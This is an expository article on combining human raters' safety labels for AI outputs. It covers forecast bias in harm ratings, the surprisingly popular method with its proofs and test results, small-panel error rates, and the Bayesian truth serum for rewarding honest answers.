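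The main analysis covers 637 raters, recruited in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rater judged about 50 images, and each image received about 32 ratings. Raters first rated how harmful or offensive they found the image, and then how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it. They answered both questions on a five-point scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely), with an "unsure" option.

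Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, compared each rater's average answers to the two questions. They found that 78.96% of raters gave higher scores for others than for themselves, 10.68% gave lower scores and 10.36% gave equal scores. About a quarter of raters scored others more than half a point higher, while only two raters scored others more than half a point lower.

The averages that Rastogi and colleagues report show the same pattern in every group.

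| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |

Some of the 79% may have been right, since a rater who is hard to offend should expect others to be more offended. If 80 raters score an image 0.5 and 20 score it 2.5, for example, the average is 0.9, and the 80 would be right to score others above themselves. But the 20 sensitive raters would have to score others far below themselves to be right, and hardly anyone in the Google study did.

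The averages provide stronger evidence. Suppose n raters score an image and their scores add up to S. For a rater who gave the score x, the perfect forecast is the average of everyone else's scores, (S − x)/(n − 1). Averaged over all n raters, these perfect forecasts equal S/n, which is also the average of the raters' own scores. Accurate forecasts of the other raters' scores must therefore have the same average as the raters' own scores. Averaging the five ethnic groups in the table gives about 0.96 for harm to self and 1.28 for harm to others. If "others" means the other raters in the pool, raters overestimated the harm others would report by about a third.

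This would be a shared error of the kind that pluralistic ignorance and the third-person effect both predict. If a safety project used the surprisingly popular method, the error would also make the method less likely to select "unsafe", because it favors answers that get more votes than raters forecast.

### Who are the others?

The weak point in this inference is that the instructions never defined "others". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have pictured anyone from the general public to a particular community. Raters can even take the phrase "any other people" to mean the most sensitive person they can imagine. If one person in ten finds an image extremely offensive (4) and the rest find it harmless (0), its average score is 0.4, but a rater who thinks the question is whether anyone would mind might reasonably answer 4.

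Raters' comments suggest that many thought of particular people. One worried that "maybe africans will get offended" by a set of pictures, and another thought that an image could be traumatic for women who had been sexually harassed at work. These judgments concern an affected minority, so the pool's average is the wrong standard for assessing them.

Raters who had the general public in mind may have been right too. The researchers recruited only people in the United States or the United Kingdom who had opted in to studies with harmful content. These people are probably less easily upset than the average adult, so the public's average would probably be higher than the pool's.

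But thinking of a more sensitive group may not fully explain the difference. Black raters reported the most harm to themselves of any group in the table, averaging 1.20, yet South Asian, East Asian and Latinx raters all gave "others" a higher average. They could still have been right if they pictured a different affected group for each image, which the averages can't rule out.

The released data allow a better check. According to Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025), the files contain every rater's answers to both questions, with an anonymous ID and the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. For each image, an analyst could take each rater's score for "others" and subtract the average of the other raters' own scores. The result would show whether the overestimate is similar for all images, and so easy to subtract, or concentrated in some, such as the sexual ones. The same files would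 show whether scores for "others" identify the images that other raters found worst, and whether they fit the most sensitive group better than the pool as a whole. Google shares the images only on request, but this analysis doesn't need them. It couldn't show whom each rater had in mind, because raters weren't asked.

The groups differed less when rating harm to others than when rating harm to themselves. A randomly chosen woman's score is higher than a randomly chosen man's with a probability of 0.55 for harm to self and 0.52 for harm to others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the corresponding probability falls from 0.57 to 0.53. This resembles the convergence between Democrats and Republicans on political statements, and it is no better as evidence that raters predict others accurately.

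Women and non-White raters also showed a smaller difference between self and others than men and White raters did. To test whether this was because the images often depicted women and racial minorities, Wang and colleagues removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images from the comparison of women and men, and the 200 images concerning race or nationality from the comparison of White and non-White raters. The results hardly changed, so recognizing one's own group in a picture doesn't seem to explain the smaller difference.

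How a developer combines the two answers also matters. To judge how many harmful images automatic safety classifiers miss, Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two scores and used the most common result for each image as the reference. Since most raters gave higher scores for others than for themselves, this reference depends heavily on forecasts. If the forecasts are too high, some of the "missed" images are ones that few raters found harmful themselves. In an earlier report on the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues warned that considering harm to others may lead raters to overestimate actual harm.

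### Predicting what the other party finds offensive

When a question names a group, researchers can compare the forecasts with that group's own answers. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) did this by asking American Democrats, Republicans and Independents how offensive they found a comment and how offensive members of each of the other two groups would find it. The study used 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, of which 1,110 were general, 600 contained the word "abortion" and 600 the word "gun". The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. The design called for about 20 raters per comment, with at least six from each group.

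The researchers reduced each group's answers to a majority verdict and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table compares each group's forecasts with a simple baseline that uses the forecasters' own verdicts as the prediction.

| Forecasters and target group | General: own verdicts | General: forecasts | Abortion: own verdicts | Abortion: forecasts |
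|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Republicans for Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Democrats for Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

On general comments, forecasting the other group's reaction was about as accurate as assuming it would react as one does, with the two figures never differing by more than 0.04. On abortion, forecasts were less accurate than that assumption in all six cases. Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well about which of these comments were offensive, but each group expected the other to react differently, so its forecasts matched the other's judgments only about half as well as its own judgments did. Hoch's married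 couples would likewise have predicted better by projecting their own views. On guns, all the figures for both methods lie between −0.04 and 0.04.

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and the least understood group. On general comments, Republicans predicted Democrats less well than Independents did, and predicted Independents less well than Democrats did. Neither Democrats nor Independents scored above 0.37 when predicting Republicans. These differences are modest, and they partly reflect that Democrats and Independents agreed most to begin with, which made it easier for them to predict each other.

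Part of the ranking also depends on how agreement is measured. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalyzed the data with several other measures and found that Independents were better than Democrats at predicting Republicans on every one. In the original figures for general comments, Democrats were slightly ahead, 0.37 to 0.35. In both analyses, Independents were better than Republicans at predicting Democrats.

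Forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong, which is a more useful finding for anyone designing a labeling project. For general comments, Democrats' and Independents' forecasts of what offends Republicans agreed with each other at 0.49, noticeably better than either matched Republicans' own judgments. In an extreme case, the abortion comments, Republicans and Independents largely agreed on what would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, but their forecasts had no relation to what Democrats said. The two groups apparently shared a picture of Democrats that was wrong for these comments. A developer who used agreement among forecasters as a sign of quality would have trusted these forecasts most.

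Some of the low scores may reflect noisy targets more than poor forecasting. Pandita and colleagues found little agreement within each party about what was personally offensive, from 0.14 among Republicans to 0.21 among Independents on a scale where 1 is perfect. With so little agreement, the majority verdict of six or seven people is unstable. If 60% of Republicans would find a comment offensive, a panel of seven will reach the opposite verdict about 29% of the time, and a perfect forecaster would appear to be wrong. This could explain much of the near-zero agreement on guns, where the groups' own verdicts didn't match either. It can't so easily explain the results for the abortion comments, where the Republicans' and Independents' own verdicts predicted each other about twice as well as their forecasts did.

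### Naming a group, a person or only "others"

The wording of a forecast question determines which of these errors can creep in. A developer could ask about the wrong dose for a child in at least three ways:

- How harmful would other people find this reply?
- What percentage of parents with small children would call this reply unsafe?
- Imagine you are the parent who asked. Is this reply safe?

The first wording is the easiest to write but the hardest to use, because nobody can score the answer without knowing who the other people are. It also mixes how many people would object with how strongly. The Google study used a question of this type. *Annotators with Attitudes* came closer to asking about the most sensitive reader, since it asked how offensive a post could seem "to anyone". Answers to such questions may help identify items worth reviewing again, but they are poor estimates of an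 average.

With the second wording, the developer can ask some actual parents and calculate the error. But when the wording names a group, raters who know few of its members may fall back on a stereotype, as the raters of the abortion comments seem to have done. Group averages can also mislead on a single item. Wang and colleagues describe an image, whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, that every non-Black rater labeled unsafe and every Black rater labeled safe. An outsider might expect Black raters to object most to such an image, because they reported the most personal harm overall in the Google study.

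Asking about two groups side by side may help, as it did when Duan and colleagues had outsiders estimate the reactions of women and men. Showing raters how the group actually answered some earlier items may also help. This is closer to talking with the other person, which improved accuracy in the work by Eyal and colleagues, than to imagining that person's perspective, which did not.

The third wording asks for a judgment from one person's position and is the closest to the instructions that failed in the 25 experiments. It may remind a rater that a child's health is at stake, which could make them read more carefully. But it doesn't teach them any medicine, so a rater who doesn't know the correct dose will imagine a parent grateful for a clear answer and still click "safe".

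These comparisons are indirect because the studies differ in their items, raters, answer scales and wording. Even within one study, prompts can differ in more than the perspective they ask for. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to score the DIVE images, either with no mention of a viewpoint or from the perspective of a named gender, age group and ethnicity. The rank correlation with that group's human ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23. However, only the second prompt told the model that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so the improvement may have come largely from explaining the scale.

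## How does the surprisingly popular method find cases where the majority is wrong?

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right. The argument fails when most people share the same misleading impression, as they do about the wrong dose for a child. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec instead describes a crowd in which some evidence is widely known and some is known mainly to small groups.

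The surprisingly popular method looks for such a group by comparing votes with forecasts. It picks the answer that gets more votes than raters forecast. In the dosing example, that answer is "unsafe", which got 30% of the votes against an average forecast of 17.5%. The method overrules a large majority without requiring the developer to have an answer key or a record of each rater's past accuracy. It relies on the same forecast bias that makes forecasts a poor substitute for votes in large panels.

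### A proof with two possible worlds

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for ideal raters. Suppose the dose is dangerous in one possible world and fine in another. In the first world, a share u = 30% of raters would vote "unsafe". In the second, a share s = 10% would, because some people would be suspicious of a correct dose. Raters know u and s but not which world they are in.

1. "Unsafe" votes are more common when the reply really is dangerous, so u is greater than s.
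2. A rater who thinks the reply is dangerous with probability q forecasts q × u + (1 − q) × s. Someone who is undecided between the two worlds forecasts 20%.
3. Every such forecast lies between s and u, and so does the average of all forecasts. It equals u only if every rater is certain that the reply is dangerous, and s only if every rater is certain that it is fine.
4. In a very large crowd, the actual share of "unsafe" votes is u if the reply is dangerous, which is above the average forecast. If the reply is fine, the actual share is s, which is below it. Either way, the correct answer gets more votes than forecast.

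The first step does most of the work, and it follows from how people vote. Raters who vote "unsafe" consider danger more likely than raters who vote "safe" do. Since all of them started from the same probability, the "unsafe" voters must on average have moved above it. Bayes' rule then gives

u/s = (odds of danger, given an "unsafe" vote) / (odds of danger beforehand),

which is greater than 1. Nothing here requires u to be above 50%, so the correct answer can win with a minority of the votes. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) puts the result in a single chain: the share expected if the reply is fine is lower than the forecast of a "safe" voter, which is lower than the forecast of an "unsafe" voter, which is lower than the share expected if the reply is dangerous.

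In the dosing example, the "unsafe" voters forecast a 35% share for "unsafe", above the actual 30%, even though ideal raters in a very large crowd would never overestimate the correct answer's share. The rule still works because only the average forecast across all raters has to be below the actual share.

The forecasts also determine how many votes an answer needs to win. Suppose a share p of raters vote "unsafe" and forecast that 35% of raters will do so, while the rest forecast 10%. The average forecast is then 0.10 + 0.25 × p, and the vote share exceeds it when p is greater than 0.10/0.75, or 13.3%. The method would therefore choose "unsafe" with 14 votes in 100, while a majority vote would require 51. In general, if "unsafe" voters forecast a and "safe" voters forecast b, the threshold is b/(1 − a + b).

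Ideal raters with these forecasts would also have expected 13.3% "unsafe" votes before reading the reply. The figures match because the raters' average forecast lies between that expectation and the actual vote, so the vote exceeds the forecast exactly when it exceeds the expectation. In effect, the method tests whether an item drew more "unsafe" votes than raters expect from items of its kind.

With three or more answers, such as a list of hazards, several answers can beat their forecasts at once. Prelec and colleagues have a more general rule for this case, which requires raters to forecast the share of every answer. To score answer k, the developer takes the following ratio for each answer i, adds up the ratios and multiplies the sum by k's share of the votes:

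(share of i forecast by people who voted k) / (share of k forecast by people who voted i).

The answer with the highest score wins. In the dosing example, "unsafe" scores 0.30 × (1 + 0.65/0.10) = 2.25 and "safe" scores 0.70 × (1 + 0.10/0.65) = 0.81. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to simpler questions, because it would be impractical to forecast the share of every possible ranking of several items.

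### Why confidence is not enough

Prelec and colleagues show that a simpler remedy, giving more weight to votes from raters who say they are confident, can fail even with ideal raters. Their example uses two statements: that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (false, it is Harrisburg) and that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (true). In their constructed numbers, two thirds of people answer "true" to each statement and are on average 67% sure, while the rest answer "false" and are 83% sure. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give both statements the same verdict, so it gets one wrong, but a rule that also uses people's forecasts of others' answers can tell the statements apart.

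| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that the statement is true | 58% | 33% |
| "True" votes expected if it is true | 95% | 67% |
| "True" votes expected if it is false | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "true" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Forecast by people who vote "true" | 86% | 50% |
| Forecast by people who vote "false" | 71% | 25% |
| Average forecast | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | false | true |

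Two thirds is a low vote for a statement like the first, which would get 95% if it were true, but it is the highest vote the second could get. Votes and confidence don't show how people would have voted if the other answer were correct. The general theorem is that, for any pattern of votes and confidence, any answer could be the correct one under some combination of starting beliefs and evidence that produces the same pattern.

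Confidence can still be useful, but no rule based only on votes and confidence can be right in every case. The surprisingly popular rule can be, if its assumptions hold.

### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee for a two-answer question depends on several assumptions:

- One answer is correct, or at least best supported by the evidence that raters have between them.
- Raters share a common prior. They start from the same beliefs and know how the votes would split in each possible world.
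- Given the truth, each rater's private information is an independent draw from the same source.
- Raters vote for the answer they find more likely, work out their forecasts by Bayes' rule and report both honestly.
- The crowd is so large that chance hardly affects the vote.

Real raters will break most of these assumptions, but some violations do little harm. Many people probably forecast the vote in the world they believe in instead of averaging over two possible worlds. Prelec and colleagues point out that the method still picks the correct answer, because people who believe in the correct world forecast that answer's share of the vote accurately and the others forecast it too low.

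Raters who find the forecast too hard and enter 50% pull the outcome back toward the majority's answer. In the dosing example, the method would switch back to "safe" if about 39% of raters did this, whichever way they voted. The effect is similar if raters as a group overestimate how strict other people are, as the Google image ratings suggest. If every forecast of the "unsafe" share rose by 13 points, "unsafe" votes would no longer be more common than forecast.

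A misinformed minority is a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot gives correct advice about a vaccine, and 8% of raters call it unsafe because they believe a false rumor. They forecast that 20% of raters will agree with them, while everyone else forecasts 3%. The average forecast is 4.4%, so "unsafe" is surprisingly popular and the method labels good advice as harmful. The first step of the proof fails here because belief in the rumor would be no more common if the vaccine were dangerous. The method detects minorities that are larger than people expect, whether or not they are well informed. It can also miss a real concern when raters overestimate how many people share it.

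### Capitals, trivia, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of question with known answers. For the state capitals, groups of 51, 32 and 33 people, mostly students, judged 50 statements that each named a state's largest city as its capital. In the general-knowledge quiz, 39 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 80 statements. Twenty-five dermatologists, averaging about ten years' experience, judged whether the skin lesions in 80 photographs were benign or malignant. Biopsies had already established the correct diagnoses. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students judged whether each of 90 artworks cost more than $30,000.

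Over all 490 items, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. (The paper reports 290 items with confidence ratings, but the three studies that collected these ratings had only 210 items in total.) The method had the highest Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, in every study.

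The method's gains varied a good deal. It made 48% fewer errors than majority vote on a quiz about state capitals, but that quiz suits it unusually well. The largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so the obvious guess is usually wrong, and people who know the real capital tend to know that others don't.

The reduction was only 14% on general knowledge, even though the researchers had chosen questions that a pilot group's majority got wrong about half the time. The forecasts gave the method little information, because the average forecast lay between 40% and 60% on 81% of items, compared with 22% in the other studies. This was the only study with paid online workers, so it is probably the closest to ordinary labeling.

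The art study is a useful model for rare harms. Most artworks are cheap, so someone who doesn't recognize a painting will sensibly guess a low price. When many people do this, the vote counts the same general knowledge repeatedly. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of professionals called it expensive only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias toward low prices.

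A developer could also lower the threshold, such as by labeling an item unsafe whenever a quarter of raters object, and tune that figure on items with known answers. This would take no extra rating time. The 2017 experiments compared the surprisingly popular method with majority and confidence rules, but not with an adjusted threshold. Forecasts have an advantage if the right threshold differs from item to item, or if no items have known answers.

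Later quizzes support the basic finding. *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning* reanalyzes answers that 89 people gave to the 50 statements about capitals for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*. The majority was wrong on 24 statements, while the surprisingly popular answer was wrong on seven. On 500 true-or-false statements from school science, the method reduced errors from 114 to 81. It helped most on statements of medium difficulty, where it made 15 errors and the majority made 29. On the easiest 100 statements, it made four errors and the majority made three. The majority is seldom wrong on easy questions, so the method has few errors to correct and can introduce new ones.

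### Football games and elections

The method has done less well at predicting events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi tested it on all 256 games of the 2017 National Football League season, using an average of about 18 participants a week who rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable". They first reported 174 correct predictions, slightly more than the 172.5 for a simple majority, which got half a point for a tie. After another researcher, Marcellin Martinie, alerted them to errors caused by a coding mistake, their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowered the figure to 170, slightly below the majority.

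The method can overturn a lopsided vote because of a small difference between actual and predicted votes. In one example, only 22% of participants expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but on average participants predicted that 20% would pick the Browns. The Browns were therefore more popular than predicted, so the method picked them, but the Steelers won. In a group of 18, 22% is four people, and with one fewer vote for the Browns the method would have correctly picked the Steelers.

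*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies with students, online workers and basketball fans. The researchers also identified the participants who did best on a knowledge quiz. The table shows the share of events each rule predicted correctly.

| Participants and events | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
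|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Students with high quiz scores, same games | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Online workers, 110 US election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Self-rated experts, same races | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Workers with high quiz scores, same races | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball fans, 465 games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The method made no clear difference for ordinary participants. Among people who had shown they knew the subject, it narrowly beat the next-best rule each time, by one football game, three election races and six or seven basketball games. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The self-rated election experts did worse than the full sample under every rule, which suggests that a developer looking for knowledgeable raters should test their knowledge instead of asking them to rate it.

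Small studies like these can easily miss a real advantage. When Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal raters answering 50 questions in groups of 30, the method was significantly better than majority vote in only about 40% of the simulated studies. There is also good reason to expect less from the method on questions about the future, because nobody knows next week's football score, whereas some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Some raters may likewise know that a dose given in a reply is wrong, but predicting whether a user will act on a vague reply about revenge is more like predicting a football game.

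### Giving more weight to better forecasters

The basic surprisingly popular rule treats all raters alike, but their forecasts may also show which raters to trust. *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning* groups people by their answer and picks the answer of the group that better forecast the crowd's average estimate. This method was wrong on two of the 50 statements about capitals, compared with seven for the basic rule, and on 79 of the 500 statements about science, compared with 81.

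The same idea works with votes. In the dosing example, the "unsafe" raters predicted that 35% would vote "unsafe" and the "safe" raters predicted 10%. The actual share was 30%, so the "unsafe" raters were closer and their answer wins again. With these forecasts, "unsafe" wins whenever its vote share is above 22.5%, the midpoint of the two predictions. The surprisingly popular rule needs only 13.3%, so this variant is more cautious about choosing "unsafe".

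Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, weight individual raters instead. Each rater estimates the probability that a statement is true and predicts the average of the other raters' estimates. The rater's weight is the distance between the two numbers, on the theory that people with strong private information expect others to differ from them. Suppose the 30 "unsafe" raters consider danger 90% likely and expect others to say 30% on average, while the 70 "safe" raters say 20% and expect 25%. Each "unsafe" rater then gets a weight of 60, and each "safe" rater gets a weight of 5. The weighted average is 79%, while the plain average is 41%.

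The researchers used answers from 459 people to the 500 science statements and pushed the weighted averages further toward 0% or 100%. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the result was 6.6 points better than a plain average and 3.4 points better than the next-best method they tested. The researchers don't claim that their method helps on every question. One weakness is that someone who believes a false rumor and knows that few others do also gets a high weight.

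Professional raters judge hundreds of items, so a developer can also look for expertise across items. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) estimates how much more often each rater receives the correct information than others do. If an ordinary rater has a 40% chance of receiving it on some item, a rater with an expertise of 0.5 has a 70% chance, halfway between 40% and 100%. The model also allows for careless votes and noisy forecasts, and it gives a probability for each answer instead of just selecting one. It performed well on the data from the 2017 experiments, and adding raters' confidence did not improve it.

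### What happens with three or five raters

Safety and preference projects usually have far fewer raters per item than these experiments did, which makes a threshold of 13.3% a problem. Suppose raters forecast 35% and 10% as before, and they vote "unsafe" 30% of the time on dangerous replies and 10% of the time on harmless replies that look similar. The table shows how often the surprisingly popular rule flags each kind of reply as unsafe, and how often the majority flags the dangerous ones.

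| Raters | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Dangerous replies caught | Dangerous replies caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 16% |
| 20 | 32% | 96% | 2% |
| 50 | 23% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 100 | 12% | over 99% | under 1% |

With up to seven raters, a single "unsafe" vote is more than 13.3% of the total, so the rule flags any reply that even one rater objects to. The chance that none of five raters objects to a harmless reply is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the rule wrongly flags the other 41%. Going from three raters to five makes this worse because two more people might object. Even with 100 raters, the rule wrongly flags about 12% of harmless replies, because on average 10% of raters vote "unsafe" on such replies, which is close to the 13.3% threshold.

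The consequences depend on how rare dangerous replies are. If 20 replies in 1,000 are dangerous, a panel of five using this rule catches about 17 of them but also flags about 400 harmless ones. Majority vote catches three of the dangerous replies and flags about eight harmless ones. A developer who wants a list of replies for experts to check might accept 400 false alarms, but one who trains a classifier directly on the labels could not.

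Prelec and colleagues report good results for small groups in simulations with as few as six raters. But they drew the starting probabilities and vote shares at random, so each answer was right about equally often. In safety work, harmless items normally outnumber dangerous ones, so most of the rule's mistakes will be false alarms.

The more cautious rule, which compares the two groups' forecasting errors, flags a reply only if at least two of the five raters object. It would wrongly flag about 8% of harmless replies and catch 47% of dangerous ones. This may be a better compromise for a panel of five, though the figures again assume that every rater forecasts exactly 35% or 10%.

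Items that look innocent are another problem, because low forecasts also lower the threshold. Suppose the reply is a soup recipe. Raters who call it safe forecast 1% "unsafe" votes, and anyone who calls it unsafe forecasts 5%. The threshold is then 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, so one mistaken click among 50 raters (2%) is enough for the method to label the recipe unsafe.

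## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward honest answers?

The surprisingly popular method can correct a vote only if raters say what they think. If the 30 raters who notice the wrong dose click "safe" anyway, the developer has no minority vote to compare with the forecasts. Some ways of paying raters encourage them to hide their disagreement like this.

Suppose a developer pays a rater a dollar whenever their answer matches that of another randomly chosen rater. A rater who thinks the dose is dangerous, but expects only 35% of the others to agree, can expect 35 cents for answering "unsafe" and 65 cents for answering "safe". Raters therefore earn the most by guessing what most people will say. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, Lehmann (2025) gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but does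 better by writing "lynx", because few others will know the species. A project that drops raters for disagreeing too often with the majority creates the same incentive, even if it doesn't pay for agreement.

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) removed the pressure to agree with the majority by rewarding answers that are more common than raters predicted. An answer that 30% of raters choose can earn more than one that 70% choose. Raters who expect to be outnumbered no longer have a reason to hide their view, as long as they think it is more common than the group as a whole expects.

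### Scoring the wrong dose

An answer k earns

log(share of raters choosing k / geometric mean of the forecasts for k).

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. In the dosing example, 30 raters forecast that 35% would answer "unsafe" and 70 forecast 10%, so the geometric mean is 0.35^0.3 × 0.10^0.7, or about 14.6%. The actual share was 30%, so with natural logarithms an "unsafe" answer scores ln(0.30/0.146), or about +0.72. The geometric mean of the forecasts for "safe" is 81.6% and the actual share was 70%, so a "safe" answer scores about −0.15.

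The forecast earns a positive constant times the sum, over all answers, of

actual share × log(forecast share / actual share).

A perfect forecast earns zero and any other forecast loses points. With the constant at 1, the 30 raters who forecast 35% lose less than 0.01, for a total of about +0.72 each. The 70 who forecast 10% lose another 0.15, for a total of about −0.31 each. Together, the 30 gain 21.5 points and the 70 lose 21.5, because scores always sum to zero when the constant is 1. A developer who doesn't want raters to owe money therefore has to add a flat fee or pay a bonus to the highest scorers.

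The 70 raters lose points even though they answered honestly. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare this to an exam. Two students who give different answers can't both be right, but each does best by giving the answer they believe. So a low score on one item doesn't indicate that a rater lied.

### Why honest raters expect to score well

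Raters answer before they know the scores, so their incentives depend on the scores they expect. Suppose each rater is sure that their own forecast is right and knows what raters with the other view will forecast. Their expected answer scores are then as follows.

| Rater's real view | Expected score for answering "unsafe" | Expected score for answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is unsafe (forecasts 35%) | +0.81 | −0.21 |
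| The reply is safe (forecasts 10%) | −0.13 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of rater expect to score highest by answering honestly. A rater who sees the danger thinks that 35% will answer "unsafe" and knows that people who see no danger will predict a lower share. The group's forecast should therefore be too low, which makes "unsafe" a good answer. A rater who sees no danger can reason similarly about "safe". But the first rater has a much stronger incentive to be honest, because they would lose about 1.03 points by hiding their view, while the second would lose only 0.16.

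The Bayesian truth serum rewards honest answers because people who hold a view forecast more support for it than people who don't, whether from false consensus or from treating their own reaction as evidence. If everyone knew that exactly 30% would answer "unsafe", all the forecasts would be 30%, both answers would score zero, and raters would gain nothing by being honest. The incentive could therefore fade in a team whose raters have worked together long enough to predict each other well.

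Prelec's theorem also covers raters who are unsure of the shares. Let W be the true state of affairs, here that the dose is dangerous or that it is fine. In a very large crowd of honest, ideal raters, the share who give answer k is P(k | W), the probability of that answer given the truth. Another rater, whose own answer is j, forecasts P(k | j). If raters' private information is independent given the truth, Bayes' rule gives

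P(k | W) / P(k | j) = P(W | k and j) / P(W | j).

The right-hand side is the factor by which hearing answer k would raise the probability that the other rater assigns to the truth. The answer score is the logarithm of this factor, averaged over the other raters. So an answer scores higher the more it would move other raters toward the truth.

If a rater's honest answer is i and they learned that the other rater answered j, they would assign each possible state W the probability P(W | i and j). By answering k, they in effect submit P(W | k and j) instead, and they earn the logarithm of the probability they submitted for the true state. Their answer does not affect P(W | j). Under a logarithmic payment, people maximize their expected earnings by submitting the probabilities they actually believe, so this rater does best by giving their honest answer, i.

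The argument assumes that the other raters are honest. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater expects to gain by being the only one to deviate, but the rule has other equilibria.

### Conditions that real raters may not meet

Like the proof for the surprisingly popular method, the theorem needs a very large crowd and a common prior. Under a common prior, raters who give the same answer should make the same forecast, but Weaver and Prelec note that people who agree often make quite different forecasts. They also doubt that people have any belief about a crowd separate from their own opinion.

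Extreme forecasts can also make scores infinite. In the dosing example, a forecast of 10% "unsafe" loses 0.15 points, 1% loses 0.78, and 0.01% loses 2.15. A forecast of 0% loses an unlimited amount, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It also makes the geometric mean of the forecasts for "unsafe" zero, which gives everyone who answered "unsafe" an infinite score. Many raters will type 0% for a reply that looks harmless, so a developer should accept only forecasts from 1% to 99%.

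Raters must also believe that honest answers will earn them more, and few will work through the logarithmic scoring formula. Prelec's solution was to tell people, without explaining the formula, that they will maximize their earnings by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and objects that the statement may be false, since it holds only if the other raters are honest and the theorem's assumptions are met. Raters who discover a case where it is false may stop trusting the developer's instructions.

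### Panels of three

With few raters, the rule can reward lying even when everyone else is honest. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example that is easy to adapt to safety labels. Three raters judge an item. There is a 70% chance that 80% of people would call it unsafe, and a 30% chance that only 10% would. A rater who finds it unsafe should expect each of the others to agree with 76% probability.

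If the other raters are honest, this rater's expected total score is −0.450 for an honest answer and +0.298 for a false one, with the same honest forecast in both cases. In a very large crowd, the rater would expect about +0.19 for an honest answer and −0.24 for a false one.

With a panel of three, Prelec's small-group formula makes "unsafe" look less popular than forecast almost by construction. Each calculation leaves out the rater and one other person, so only one answer is left to count. The formula then adds one imaginary vote for each side to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the measured share for "unsafe" can only be one third or two thirds. A rater who finds the item unsafe forecasts 76%, which is higher than either.

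Witkowski and Parkes's own rule works for any group of three or more, provided that the question has two answers and raters share a common prior. To pay the first of three raters, the developer takes these steps:

1. Start from the second rater's forecast for "unsafe".
2. Move it up if the first rater answered "unsafe" and down if they answered "safe". The size of the move is the forecast's distance from 0% or from 100%, whichever is smaller.
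3. Use the result, y, as a prediction of the third rater's answer. It earns 2y − y² if the third rater answers "unsafe" and 1 − y² if not.
4. Score the first rater's own forecast by the same formula and add the two scores.

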